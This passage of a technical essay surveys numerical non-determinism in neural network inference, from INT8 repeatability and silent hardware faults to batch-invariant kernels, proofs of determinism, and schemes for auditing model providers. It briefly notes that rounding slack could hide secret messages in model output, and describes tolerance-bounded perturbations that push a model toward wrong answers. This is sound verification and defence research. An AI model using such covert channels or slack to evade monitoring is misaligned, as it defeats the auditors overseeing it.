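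The exactness also covers only the sum, not the scaling back to eight bits, where a chip maker may round halfway cases up, down or to the nearest even number. In the essay *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network API?* (2021), an engineer warned that integer results on Android phones could vary with the hardware driver, and that anyone who wants to replay a car's decisions exactly would have to track every driver version. The essay is old, but the Raspberry Pi study does not settle the question for phones, because it tested neither a phone nor the separate AI accelerators that many phones contain.

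Its sample is also small. The switch of provider involved one small network on one board, and the practical networks ran on two boards. All the networks were convolutional image classifiers, and the tests included no language models or microcontrollers. The integer argument applies more widely than the measurements, because any kernel that adds byte products exactly in 32 bits must give the same total. A developer can rely on that argument wherever the manufacturer documents the kernel.

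Even when INT8 outputs are identical across devices, they can differ from those of the original network. Compared with floating point, quantisation changed the label of 2.7 per cent of pictures in the small network, 8.0 per cent in MobileNetV2 and 6.8 per cent in ResNet50V2. For the two larger networks, the changes were the same on both boards. Converting to INT8 for repeatability thus replaces variation between devices, which developers could not have tested in full, with a single known change in the model that they can test before release.

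### Faults without an error message

A damaged or disturbed chip may fail to do what its instructions specify without reporting an error. Meta (2025) calls such undetected errors silent data corruptions and warns that they can harm both training and inference. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a test of an embedded chip in a proton beam. In one series of 100 pictures, the first 61 labels were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although none of the pictures showed a bird. Results kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and the system log recorded no error. Running each picture twice on the same chip might not have exposed the fault, since the wrong label persisted through 39 different inputs. A beam test is meant to provoke faults, so it does not show how often a phone would fail in normal use. In data centres, *SDCs in the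 Wild* (2026) found that silent faults in GPUs often appear with age and only with particular data, so a chip may pass a general stress test and still fail at its real task. Neither integer arithmetic nor identical software protects against silent faults.

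## The case for making every run bit-identical

Most of the variation described so far has an identifiable cause, such as a different resizing method, kernel or number of processor cores. Some engineers conclude that they should remove these causes, so that the same model, input and settings always give the same output to the last bit.

Horace He argued for making every run bit-identical in a September 2025 essay from Thinking Machines. Language model output is usually sampled at random anyway, so developers tend to dismiss small numerical differences and loosen a test when it fails by a tiny amount. The essay's conclusion reads, "We reject this defeatism." On this view, the differences are ordinary engineering problems whose causes people can find and fix.

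If every honest run gives the same bits, anyone can also check a run by repeating it and comparing the results. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service built on this idea. Its operators publish a signed, encrypted record of each request and answer, and anyone who doubts an answer can have a committee run the request again. If the committee's bytes differ from the operator's, the operator loses a deposit. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the reasoning holds as long as the runs are deterministic. Comparing exact bits also removes the allowance for honest rounding differences, which a cheat could exploit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers rival states that monitor each other's AI computing under an agreement, where unexplained rounding differences could hide secret messages in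 a model's output or work that the operator never reported.

### How a busy server changes the order of a sum

The best-studied case is a language model running on a server. The server groups incoming requests into batches because a GPU processes many requests at once far more efficiently than one at a time.

In each matrix multiplication, every token in the batch supplies one row of numbers. The library divides the table of results into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one GPU core, which adds up all the products for that tile. This works well when there are enough tiles to keep every core busy. In an example from Thinking Machines, a table of 1,024 by 1,024 results is divided into only 64 tiles of 128 by 128. Nvidia's H100 GPU has 132 cores, so more than half would be idle.

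When the batch is small, a library often switches to a kernel that splits each long sum among several cores and then combines their partial totals. Engineers call this split-K, where K is the length of the sum. The library may also choose a different instruction for the tensor cores, the GPU's units for multiplying small matrices in one step, or stop using them altogether. Each of these changes alters the reduction order, which is the order in which the GPU adds up the products for a request. The number of people using the service can therefore change this order, because it affects the batch size, which affects the choice of kernel and tiles.

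Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by multiplying the same row of numbers by the same matrix twice, once alone and once as the first of 2,048 rows. The largest difference between the two results was 1,669.25. It was this large partly because each entry in the results was a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million in size. Even so, the two results would be identical in exact arithmetic.

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on which other requests are in its batch or how many there are. The simplest way to make a matrix multiplication batch-invariant is to compile one kernel with one tile size and use it for every batch, even when another kernel would be faster.

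Attention, the step in which a language model combines information from all the earlier tokens of a text, is harder to make bit-identical. The server stores information from those tokens in the KV cache to avoid computing it again, and the number of tokens in the cache can affect the reduction order. Suppose a kernel adds in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If it handles all 128 tokens together, it needs four. Thinking Machines solved this by writing the new tokens into the cache before the attention step, so that the kernel always sees one continuous list. They also set a constant piece size for when several cores share a long sum. A list of 1,000 tokens becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas the usual method would choose the number of pieces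 first and divide the list evenly, for instance into four of 250.

### Repeatable variation and true randomness

None of the steps above involves chance. A server that receives the same requests in the same batches produces exactly the same outputs. But a user cannot control what everyone else sends, so the answer seems to vary for no reason. In Cankaya's tests, the words in the other requests never affected the result; only the shape of the batch did. In prompt processing, even that effect disappeared for texts of more than about 4,000 tokens, probably because the library used a single kernel beyond that length.

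True run-to-run randomness comes from atomic additions, in which many cores add to one shared total at the same time. The hardware ensures that no contribution is lost, but the order of the additions depends on memory delays, cache state and chip temperature. Programmers can usually avoid this randomness with little loss of performance by having each core store its own partial sum and then adding the partial sums in a fixed order.

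Cankaya's tests supported Thinking Machines' point that running a language model normally involves no such race, but Cankaya also found an exception. The model Qwen3 8B gave identical results on every run with one method of compressing its weights to integers. With another method, GPTQ, the results were repeatable with one kernel but varied from run to run with a different one, whose source code contained atomic additions. This qualifies the earlier finding that INT8 gave identical bits on the Raspberry Pis, because compressing a model to integers makes its output repeatable only if the sums also use integers. The Pis seem to have added the products as integers, whereas this kernel turned the stored integers back into floating-point numbers before adding, so the order mattered again.

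Training is more prone to non-determinism than inference because some widely used kernels for computing weight updates rely on atomic additions. Deterministic replacements exist, and according to Cankaya, leading developers already prefer them.

### A thousand identical requests

To measure the effect on text, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so the first difference introduced no error, but the answers continued to diverge after it. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

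The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. They took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Both deterministic versions were early attempts that Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise.

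They also found a use for identical bits in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another adjusts the model according to how good they are. The two programs usually round differently, so the model is in effect trained on answers from a slightly different model. In one experiment, this mismatch made training collapse partway through. Training went smoothly with either bit-identical programs or an established statistical correction.

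### What determinism costs and who pays

Others adopted the idea within a year. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have a batch-invariant mode and a deterministic mode, respectively. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the software for its V4 models and, as Cankaya reports, describes the overhead as minimal. DeepSeek uses two attention kernels, one for a busy GPU and one that spreads each text over several cores when the GPU has spare capacity. Both add in the same order, so they give the same bits. Developers can therefore achieve batch invariance without using one slow kernel for everything, although writing two fast kernels that agree exactly takes more work.

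Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) make the sharpest criticism of the slowdown from deterministic inference in *LLM-42*. They ran ten ordinary requests through SGLang at 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised the total to 931. But when the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer, the server had to run the whole batch on batch-invariant kernels. This slowed the other ten requests too, and the total fell to about 415, a drop that Gond and colleagues give as 56 per cent.

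SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36 per cent when Gond and colleagues processed large sets of requests. Estimates for single kernels vary even more. Thinking Machines measured a loss of about 20 per cent for matrix multiplication compared with Nvidia's library, whereas Gond and colleagues measured 63 per cent for the same kernels on their GPU. The loss depends on the chip, the size of the matrices and how much work has gone into optimising the kernel, so no single percentage applies in every case.

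Gond and colleagues' proposed system, LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their output afterwards. It relies on the fact that rounding differences rarely change the next token, so most of the output is already right. It also relies on most GPU kernels adding numbers in the same order whenever their input has the same shape.

The server first generates a few tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, in whatever batch exists at the time. It then replays those tokens through the model in a group of fixed size, padded with dummy tokens if necessary, so that the reduction order is always the same. Suppose the first step generates three tokens. If the replay gives the same three, the server accepts them along with a fourth that the replay produces. If the replay differs at the second token, the server keeps the first, takes the replay's version of the second and discards the third. It also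 overwrites the cache with the values from the replay, since the old values could affect later tokens. The user sees only tokens that have passed the replay. Every replay yields at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck.

Replaying takes little time because the GPU can process all the tokens of a known text at once, while it has to generate new ones one by one. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. Even when every request needed a deterministic answer, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6 per cent slower on the other. More than half of the requests never needed a correction.

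Gond and colleagues argue that most traffic doesn't need determinism, and that variety is welcome in creative work. Their design suits a service that runs a few audits or regression tests among many ordinary conversations. It still requires every kernel in the replay to add numbers in the same order each time for a given input shape. Some common methods of combining results from several GPUs don't do this, so they had to choose those methods carefully.

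### A definition and a proof

A further weakness of the production modes was that nobody had defined what they were supposed to guarantee. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, September 2026) supplied a definition. It assumes a fixed configuration of weights, number formats, software and hardware, and compares any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, including the seed. The system is deterministic if both requests receive identical logits and tokens at every position that both reach, whatever else the server is doing. If one run has produced 50 tokens and the other 80, the first 50 tokens and their logits must match exactly.

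The definition covers more than batch size. A deterministic system has to give the same bits whether the server processes a long prompt whole or in pieces, whether it computes a given position while reading a prompt (prefill) or while generating text one token at a time (decode), and whether it reuses cached results for part of the text or computes them again.

Qin and colleagues tested vLLM and SGLang on an H200 GPU with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Three of the four deterministic configurations passed every comparison on Llama, but all four failed in every category on Gemma. The table gives the number of comparisons in which Gemma's logits matched exactly. FA3 and Triton are alternative sets of attention kernels.

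| System and mode | Batch size | Prompt in pieces | Prefill or decode | Cache reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
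| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

They traced some of the mismatches to their causes. In some layers, Gemma attends only to a limited window of recent tokens. The FA3 kernels use a single bound on text length for the whole batch to determine whether to enforce that limit, and the result also changes the tiles. A long prompt from one user can therefore change the arithmetic for another user's short prompt. SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decode.

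Qin and colleagues note that these mismatches need not be bugs, since the modes may serve their intended purposes well enough. A mismatch in the logits also need not change the text. But a developer who had tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode on Llama could reasonably, but wrongly, have trusted it on Gemma. This is the usual argument for proof over testing, and Qin and colleagues built the serving program Vosti so that they could prove it satisfies their definition.

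The proof has two layers. The upper layer concerns the engine, the part of the program that schedules requests and manages the cache. This layer treats each GPU operation as a black box that gives a fixed result for a given request's input, and shows that the engine always passes in the right input. The central claim is that every cached value equals what the model would get by computing that part of the text from scratch. This claim plays the same role as the equation x = r + y × q in Hoare's division program. It holds at the start, when the cache is empty, and every step of the engine preserves it, including steps that share, delete or recompute cached text. The logits therefore depend only on the request's own tokens. Equal logits and equal sampler states give equal next tokens, so the two texts stay identical.

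The lower layer justifies the black boxes. For each kernel, an automatic analyser compares two runs, such as one that processes a token in a large batch and one that processes it alone. It pairs up the operations that affect the token's result and checks that they occur in the same order and receive the same inputs. The proof doesn't need to calculate rounding error, because two computations that perform the same operations on the same bits in the same order give the same result however the hardware rounds. To make this possible, Vosti selects its kernels at startup and never changes them in response to the load.

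Attention again needs extra care, because a kernel that handles several tokens at once may process blocks of later text that a given token must ignore. The analyser proves that such blocks leave that token's running total exactly as it was. This check matters because Qin and colleagues found that, in vLLM's Triton kernels, processing an ignored block could replace one stored value with another and so change later rounding.

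The engine and the code that runs the model come to about 14,000 lines, and the proof to about 65,000. In the proof, Qin and colleagues assume that the kernel compiler and the GPU behave as expected, that their own analyser is correct, and that the statements linking the two layers mean the same thing in both. They also assume that no number in the attention step becomes infinite or undefined, which the program doesn't check while it runs. Vosti has no verified compiler like CompCert, but its tests partly make up for this, since all 5,488 comparisons across seven models matched.

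Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but processed prompts more slowly. In a simulated series of long working sessions, it finished sooner than those modes and later than SGLang's deterministic mode, which had failed the comparisons on Gemma. Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Cankaya notes that most leading models now use this design, so the strongest proof of determinism does not yet apply to them.

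### Identical bits on different hardware

Vosti's guarantee also holds only for one configuration. Alves and colleagues found that 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs matched exactly, while none matched between an H100 and the older A100. Their service therefore requires every checker to use the same type of GPU as the operator.

Different GPUs give different results partly because the libraries select different kernels for them, and partly because their tensor cores add numbers differently. Nvidia doesn't publish the details, but Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked them out by experiment in *Hawkeye*. To find which numbers a tensor core adds together first, they placed large numbers that cancel out in some input positions and tiny numbers in the rest. If the total still included the tiny numbers in full, the core must have added the large ones separately before combining them with the others.

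The A100 belongs to Nvidia's Ampere generation, whose tensor cores multiply 16 pairs of numbers at a time. They first add the running total and the first eight products, then add the other eight products to the result. The later Hopper generation, which includes the H100, adds all 16 products and the running total in one step. Within a step, the core lines up all the numbers with the largest and cuts off any digits that extend too far to the right. Suppose the first eight products include 65,504 and −65,504, one of the last eight is 0.0001, and everything else is zero. On Ampere, the two large numbers cancel in the first step and 0.0001 survives. On Hopper, 0.0001 has to line up with 65,504, so the core cuts it off and the answer is 0, a difference that no software setting can change.

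Badash and colleagues used these rules to write a program that simulates the GPUs' tensor cores on an ordinary processor. It matched the GPUs exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, which is very slow, but an auditor needs to repeat a computation only once. The program does not cover attention.

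Cankaya's emulator goes further and reproduces the blocks of a complete language model, Qwen3-4B, on an ordinary processor. Besides the tensor cores, it has to imitate the GPU's approximations for functions such as exponentials, which Cankaya obtained by feeding the hardware every possible 32-bit input and recording the outputs. It also has to merge two operations into one wherever the compiler does, because merging removes a rounding step. The blocks that process each token separately matched exactly on four types of GPU, and an attention block matched in all of the roughly 71 million values compared. On the H100, however, Nvidia's library sometimes uses an undocumented kernel for short texts, which the emulator does not reproduce. At 100 tokens, 37.9 per cent of the values in one step differed. The emulator also does not support other makers' GPUs or mixture-of-experts models.

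This work suggests a different answer to the objection that bit-identical runs are slower. The operator can run the fastest kernels available and record the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the model is divided among GPUs, and the batch size at each step. An auditor can later use this record to reproduce the output bit for bit. The record is small because almost everything in it except the batch size stays fixed while the server runs.

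The auditor also needs to check only a sample of the records. If an operator falsifies a fraction p of them, k random checks will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of catching one. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do this checking, however large the operator is. But the auditor needs the model's weights, which many companies would be reluctant to hand over.

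Cankaya concludes that an inspector may prefer kernels that are not batch-invariant. If the bits depend on the batch size, the inspector can use them to check whether the operator reported that size truthfully. The rounding errors then serve as a fingerprint of the hardware and software.

The remaining approach is to make different GPUs produce identical results in the first place. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents ReproFuse, a method that does this by avoiding tensor cores. It uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units instead, which follow a published standard that fixes the result of each operation to the last bit. ReproFuse splits long sums at fixed points and adds the parts in a fixed order. It also forbids autotuning, in which software tries several kernels on the local machine and keeps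 the fastest. In the team's test on three types of GPU, autotuning chose the same settings for only three of nine matrix shapes.

In their tests, the matrix multiplications gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100. They also compared complete answers to mathematics and science questions. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, between 31 and 100 per cent of the questions, depending on the test, produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. With LayerCast, an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues that calculates in 32 bits but does not fix the order, the figure was at most 0.51 per cent. With ReproFuse it was zero in 11 of 12 tests, and in the twelfth a single question differed by one token. The team traced the difference to the attention kernel on the H100, which ReproFuse does not control.

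ReproFuse is 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but neither uses the tensor cores, which according to Badash and colleagues are at least ten times as fast for some calculations. This is probably the largest loss of speed that anyone accepts for identical bits, and it achieves agreement only among three GPUs from one manufacturer. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues call agreement across manufacturers an open problem.

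They also report variation caused by the prompt rather than by arithmetic. The standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into every prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of the questions got different answers on different GPUs. This looked like a hardware effect until the team held the date constant.

An edge device that serves one user, such as a phone, has little reason to vary its batch size, so it mostly avoids the non-determinism that varying batch sizes cause on servers. But edge chips differ from one another much more than Nvidia's GPUs do, and integer arithmetic is the better-supported way to get identical bits on them.

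### What identical bits leave open

A deterministic engine can be wrong every time. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zero for every logit, and the same token every time, would satisfy their definition of determinism. But determinism can be proved precisely because it doesn't depend on what the right answer is. "The same as last time" is a complete and precise postcondition that applies to any model.

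A wrong answer that repeats exactly is easier to deal with than an intermittent one, because a developer can reproduce the failure, change one thing and see whether it goes away. Requiring exact repetition also exposes broken hardware. During testing, Alves and colleagues found that some runs did not match, traced the problem to faulty memory and turned on error correction to deal with it. With a looser test, they might have attributed the mismatch to rounding.

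But bit-identical execution guarantees the same output only when the input is identical, and a camera or microphone almost never receives the same input twice. With the Samsung phone's two photographs, it would have returned "bubble" for one and "water bottle" for the other on every run. For such devices, determinism is therefore mainly useful for replay. After an accident, an investigator could rerun the network on the recorded pixels to establish exactly what it computed, though someone would still have to look at the picture to judge whether the output was right.

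## The case for allowing variation within stated error bounds

Many engineers think identical bits, which they rarely need, don't justify ReproFuse's loss of speed. When the Raspberry Pi researchers switched kernels, no label changed, but a test for identical bits would have rejected all 1,000 floating-point results. The alternative is to let results vary within a stated tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as the same computation. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that what users see rarely depends on exact equality, so correctness for a neural network should mean staying within a justified margin of error.

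The hard part is justifying the error margin. If it is too small, correct runs fail, and if it is too large, wrong ones pass. Engineers can derive it from the rules of computer arithmetic or measure it on real hardware, and the two methods give very different numbers.

### How far rounding can move a sum

Numerical analysts treat each operation as exact except for a small relative error: fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), where fl(a + b) is the number the machine stores. The size of δ is at most u, the unit roundoff, which is half the gap between 1 and the next larger representable number. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The same bound holds for multiplication.

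Each output of a layer is essentially a dot product, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ. The machine rounds each product once when it multiplies, and then again at every addition that involves that product, of which there are at most n − 1. Each product therefore picks up at most n factors of the form (1 + δ). Multiplied together, n such factors differ from 1 by at most nu/(1 − nu), provided that nu is less than 1. This gives the standard worst-case bound:

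|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × (|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ|)

Each product is rounded at most n times in any order of addition, so the bound covers every reduction order. Two honest devices can differ by at most twice the bound. The bound is proportional to the sum of the products' absolute values, so when large positive and negative products nearly cancel, the permitted error can exceed the answer.

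For n = 4,096, the worst-case factor nu is 2⁻¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The error can get that large only if nearly every rounding goes in the same direction by the largest possible amount. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so numerical analysts have long used a rule of thumb that replaces n with its square root. Higham and Mary (2019) proved a version of this rule in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, the factor is roughly λ√n·u, where λ is a constant that sets the level of confidence. For n = 4,096, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ times λ.

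Higham and Mary's theorem guarantees the bound for a whole dot product with probability at least about 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²/2). At this length, λ = 4 guarantees nothing, because the formula gives a negative number, while λ = 5 gives 97 per cent and λ = 6 gives 99.99 per cent. With λ = 6 the factor is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, about a tenth of the worst case. When they computed 5,000 dot products of random numbers between 0 and 1, the bound held for all but one even with λ = 1.

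The bound's weak point is its assumption that rounding errors are random. The same sum in the same order always produces the same errors. Higham and Mary accept this and show two cases where the bound fails. In one, they added up 10⁸ non-negative products in 32-bit arithmetic. After about a million, the total was so large that many further additions left it unchanged. These losses all went in the same direction, and the error exceeded the bound. In 16-bit half precision, the same problem starts at around 10,000 terms. In the other case, every product was the same, so the machine repeated the same rounding error many times. A layer that averages a very large number of non-negative values, or an image with a big uniform area, might come close to these conditions.

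Later work weakens the assumption of independence. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, derive a square-root bound without it. Connolly, Higham and Mary, in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, study hardware that rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely. They prove that the errors on such hardware average zero, but by design its results are not repeatable.

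Neither kind of bound helps if the machine also adds in BF16. In a talk with the same title as the 2019 paper, Mary and Higham (2019) list BF16's unit roundoff as 2⁻⁸ and warn that there are no guarantees when nu is large. For n = 4,096, nu is 16. The worst-case formula requires nu to be less than 1, a condition that already fails at 256 terms, and here it would give a negative error. The square-root version gives 0.25 times λ, which is more than 100 per cent at λ = 6. The actual result can be just as bad. If a machine adds 1 to a BF16 total 4,096 times, the total stops increasing at 256, because the next representable number is 258 and 257 rounds back down. Kernels for 16-bit models therefore usually add in 32 bits and round only the final sum to 16.

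### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A bound for one sum does not give a useful bound for a whole network. The error permitted in one layer carries into the next layer's input, and after many layers the permitted range is too wide to exclude anything. Yao and colleagues therefore check one operation at a time, such as a single matrix multiplication, on inputs that both sides have accepted.

The TAO system is meant for a customer who pays a provider to run a published model and worries that the provider is secretly using a cheaper one. The provider puts down a deposit and publishes digital fingerprints of the model, the input and the output. Anyone can then rerun the model on a different GPU and object if the outputs differ too much. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands.

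TAO uses two tolerances for each operation, one theoretical and one measured. The theoretical tolerance comes from bounds like those above. For softmax, the software tracks the rounding error through the exponentials, their sum and the final division. The measured tolerance comes from running each model on 50 inputs on four types of Nvidia GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and comparing every pair. For each operation, Yao and colleagues recorded the whole spread of differences, from smallest to largest, and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. If they checked only the largest difference, a cheat could shift every number by up to that amount.

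The models they tested consist of 1,000 to 5,000 operations. Suppose a challenger disputes the output of a model with 4,096. The provider splits the list of operations in half and publishes fingerprints of the values that enter and leave each half. The challenger reruns both halves and names the first one whose outputs are outside the measured tolerance. A challenger who names the second half accepts the outputs of the first, so both sides always agree on the inputs to the disputed part. The two sides repeat this process on the disputed half, and after twelve rounds a single operation remains.

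At that point the theoretical bound is checked first, because checking it requires no trust in other people. If the provider's result is outside the bound, the provider loses the deposit. If it is inside, a committee reruns the one operation and votes on whether the result is within the measured tolerance, which works only if most of its members are honest. In tests on four models, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds and required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of a full run. Most results would never be disputed, so the penalty has to be large enough to make up for the low chance of being caught. If cheating saves a provider one dollar and is caught 5 per cent of the time, the penalty must be more than 20 dollars.

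The measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds for the two language models in the comparison, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B. For the image classifier ResNet-152, the measured errors and the theoretical bounds were both around 10⁻⁵.

Yao and colleagues tested how much a cheat could do within the tolerance. After each operation, they added small changes that stayed within it and were optimised to make the model give a particular wrong answer. The table shows the attack's highest success rate against each model among groups of targets of varying difficulty.

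| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Square-root bound (λ = 4) | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured, tripled | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured tolerances also caused no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs. They were the safest in these tests but have the least theoretical support. Only the worst-case bound holds without probabilistic assumptions, and it let through more than half of the attacks on the easiest BERT targets. The measured tolerances were calibrated on 50 inputs and four GPUs, and an honest provider's results on a new chip or library version might exceed them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and would recalibrate for each new configuration. Their attack results also cover only the attacks they tried, and someone may find a better one.

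TAO added 0.3 per cent to Qwen3-8B's running time because it uses software settings that make the libraries as repeatable as possible. But the model ran in 32-bit arithmetic, and language-model services commonly use 16 bits, so such a service would also incur the overhead of switching to 32 bits. Adapting the theory to 16-bit services would take some work. The bounds assume that the hardware rounds every result to the nearest representable number, whereas Badash, Boneh and colleagues found that Nvidia's tensor cores cut digits off.

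### Checking generated text

A numerical tolerance does not directly determine whether a text is correct, because a difference within the tolerance can still change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. Yao and colleagues suggest that both sides agree in advance on a rule for breaking ties. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how close each disputed choice was.

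The method works with the sampling procedure in vLLM and most other modern serving programs. The server adds a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. This gives every token the same chance as drawing directly from the softmax probabilities. A verifier who knows the seed can add the same random numbers to its own logits. Suppose the verifier's two highest totals are 12.31 for "know" and 12.29 for "have". If the provider's text has "have", the score for that token is the difference, 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it has a word with a total of 9.31, the score is 3, which is much more suspicious. The score is zero when both choose the same token, as they do more than 98 per cent of the time in honest runs.

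The verifier processes the finished text in one pass and averages the scores over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report how well the average separates honest from faulty set-ups as an AUC, the chance that a faulty batch scores higher than an honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the hardest of their three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
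|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Model compressed to 4 bits | 0.9776 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Cache compressed to 8 bits | 0.8317 | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

A provider who saves money by compressing the model to 4 bits would be caught within a few paragraphs of output. The small change in temperature was hard to detect because the honest runs came from a mixture of A100 and H200 GPUs, whose outputs ordinarily differed by about as much. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. The tolerance therefore has to grow with the variety of hardware it allows, and faults small enough to fall within it go undetected.

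Somebody also has to decide which set-ups count as honest. For this model, HuggingFace, another widely used program, differed from vLLM about as much as a compressed cache did, although nobody had misconfigured HuggingFace. Karvonen and colleagues excluded it from the honest group in their main analysis and say that the user must decide whether such differences are acceptable. That is reasonable, but it makes the threshold partly a choice about what to tolerate.

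Sharing the seed makes cheating harder. A simpler check, which needs no seed, measures how improbable the text is under the verifier's copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its text was as improbable on average as the original's, but their own score still detected the compression. They also tested fingerprints of the numbers inside the network, which the provider has to compute and send with the text. These fingerprints revealed 4-bit compression from just two tokens. But a provider could write any text and then compute valid fingerprints for it, so fingerprints cannot show that the model generated it.

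Checking outputs at temperature zero doesn't require the seed, so Karvonen and colleagues were able to check five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's scores were close to those of the uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A high score shows that something differs from the reference, but a person still has to find the cause.

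### An error budget for aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer that runs its own model and has tested its accuracy on the computer used for training needs to know whether the result still holds on the processor in the aircraft. It could repeat every test on that processor or reproduce the training software bit for bit, but both take a lot of work. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, proposes an approach that takes less work. It distinguishes four levels at which an embedded program can replicate a trained model, each including the one before.

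| Level | What the description of the model fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a number is too large for them |
| SL2 | The order of every operation, and the approximations for functions such as exponentials |
| SL3 | The processor's registers, arithmetic units and rounding, so that every bit matches |

ONNX, a common file format for exchanging models, does not meet even SL1, so two correct programs built from the same file may give different results. Higher levels leave smaller differences but take more work to reach.

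The error budget determines how large a difference the manufacturer can accept. One of the paper's two case studies is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. Its average error on the test data was 0.053, and the designers allowed 0.07, which leaves a margin of 0.017. If the embedded program's output never differs from the trained model's by more than 0.017, no single error can grow by more than that, so the average error stays within 0.07. An engineer can check this condition by comparing the two outputs, without knowing the helicopter's true weight.

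Valot and colleagues calculate such a margin for each accuracy measure and apply the smallest. For the weight estimator, the smallest margin comes from R², the share of the variation in the data that the model explains. R² was 0.841 and had to be at least 0.83, which by their formula allows a difference of 0.008.

But that formula is too generous. It uses the model's bias, in which errors in opposite directions cancel, but the worst case depends on the average size of the errors. Suppose a model makes two errors, +1 and −1, so that its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 1. If the embedded program pushes each error outwards by 0.1, the mean squared error rises by 0.21, to 1.21, but the formula gives a worst-case increase of only 0.01. If the formula uses the average size of the errors instead, the published figures for the weight estimator give a margin of about 0.003.

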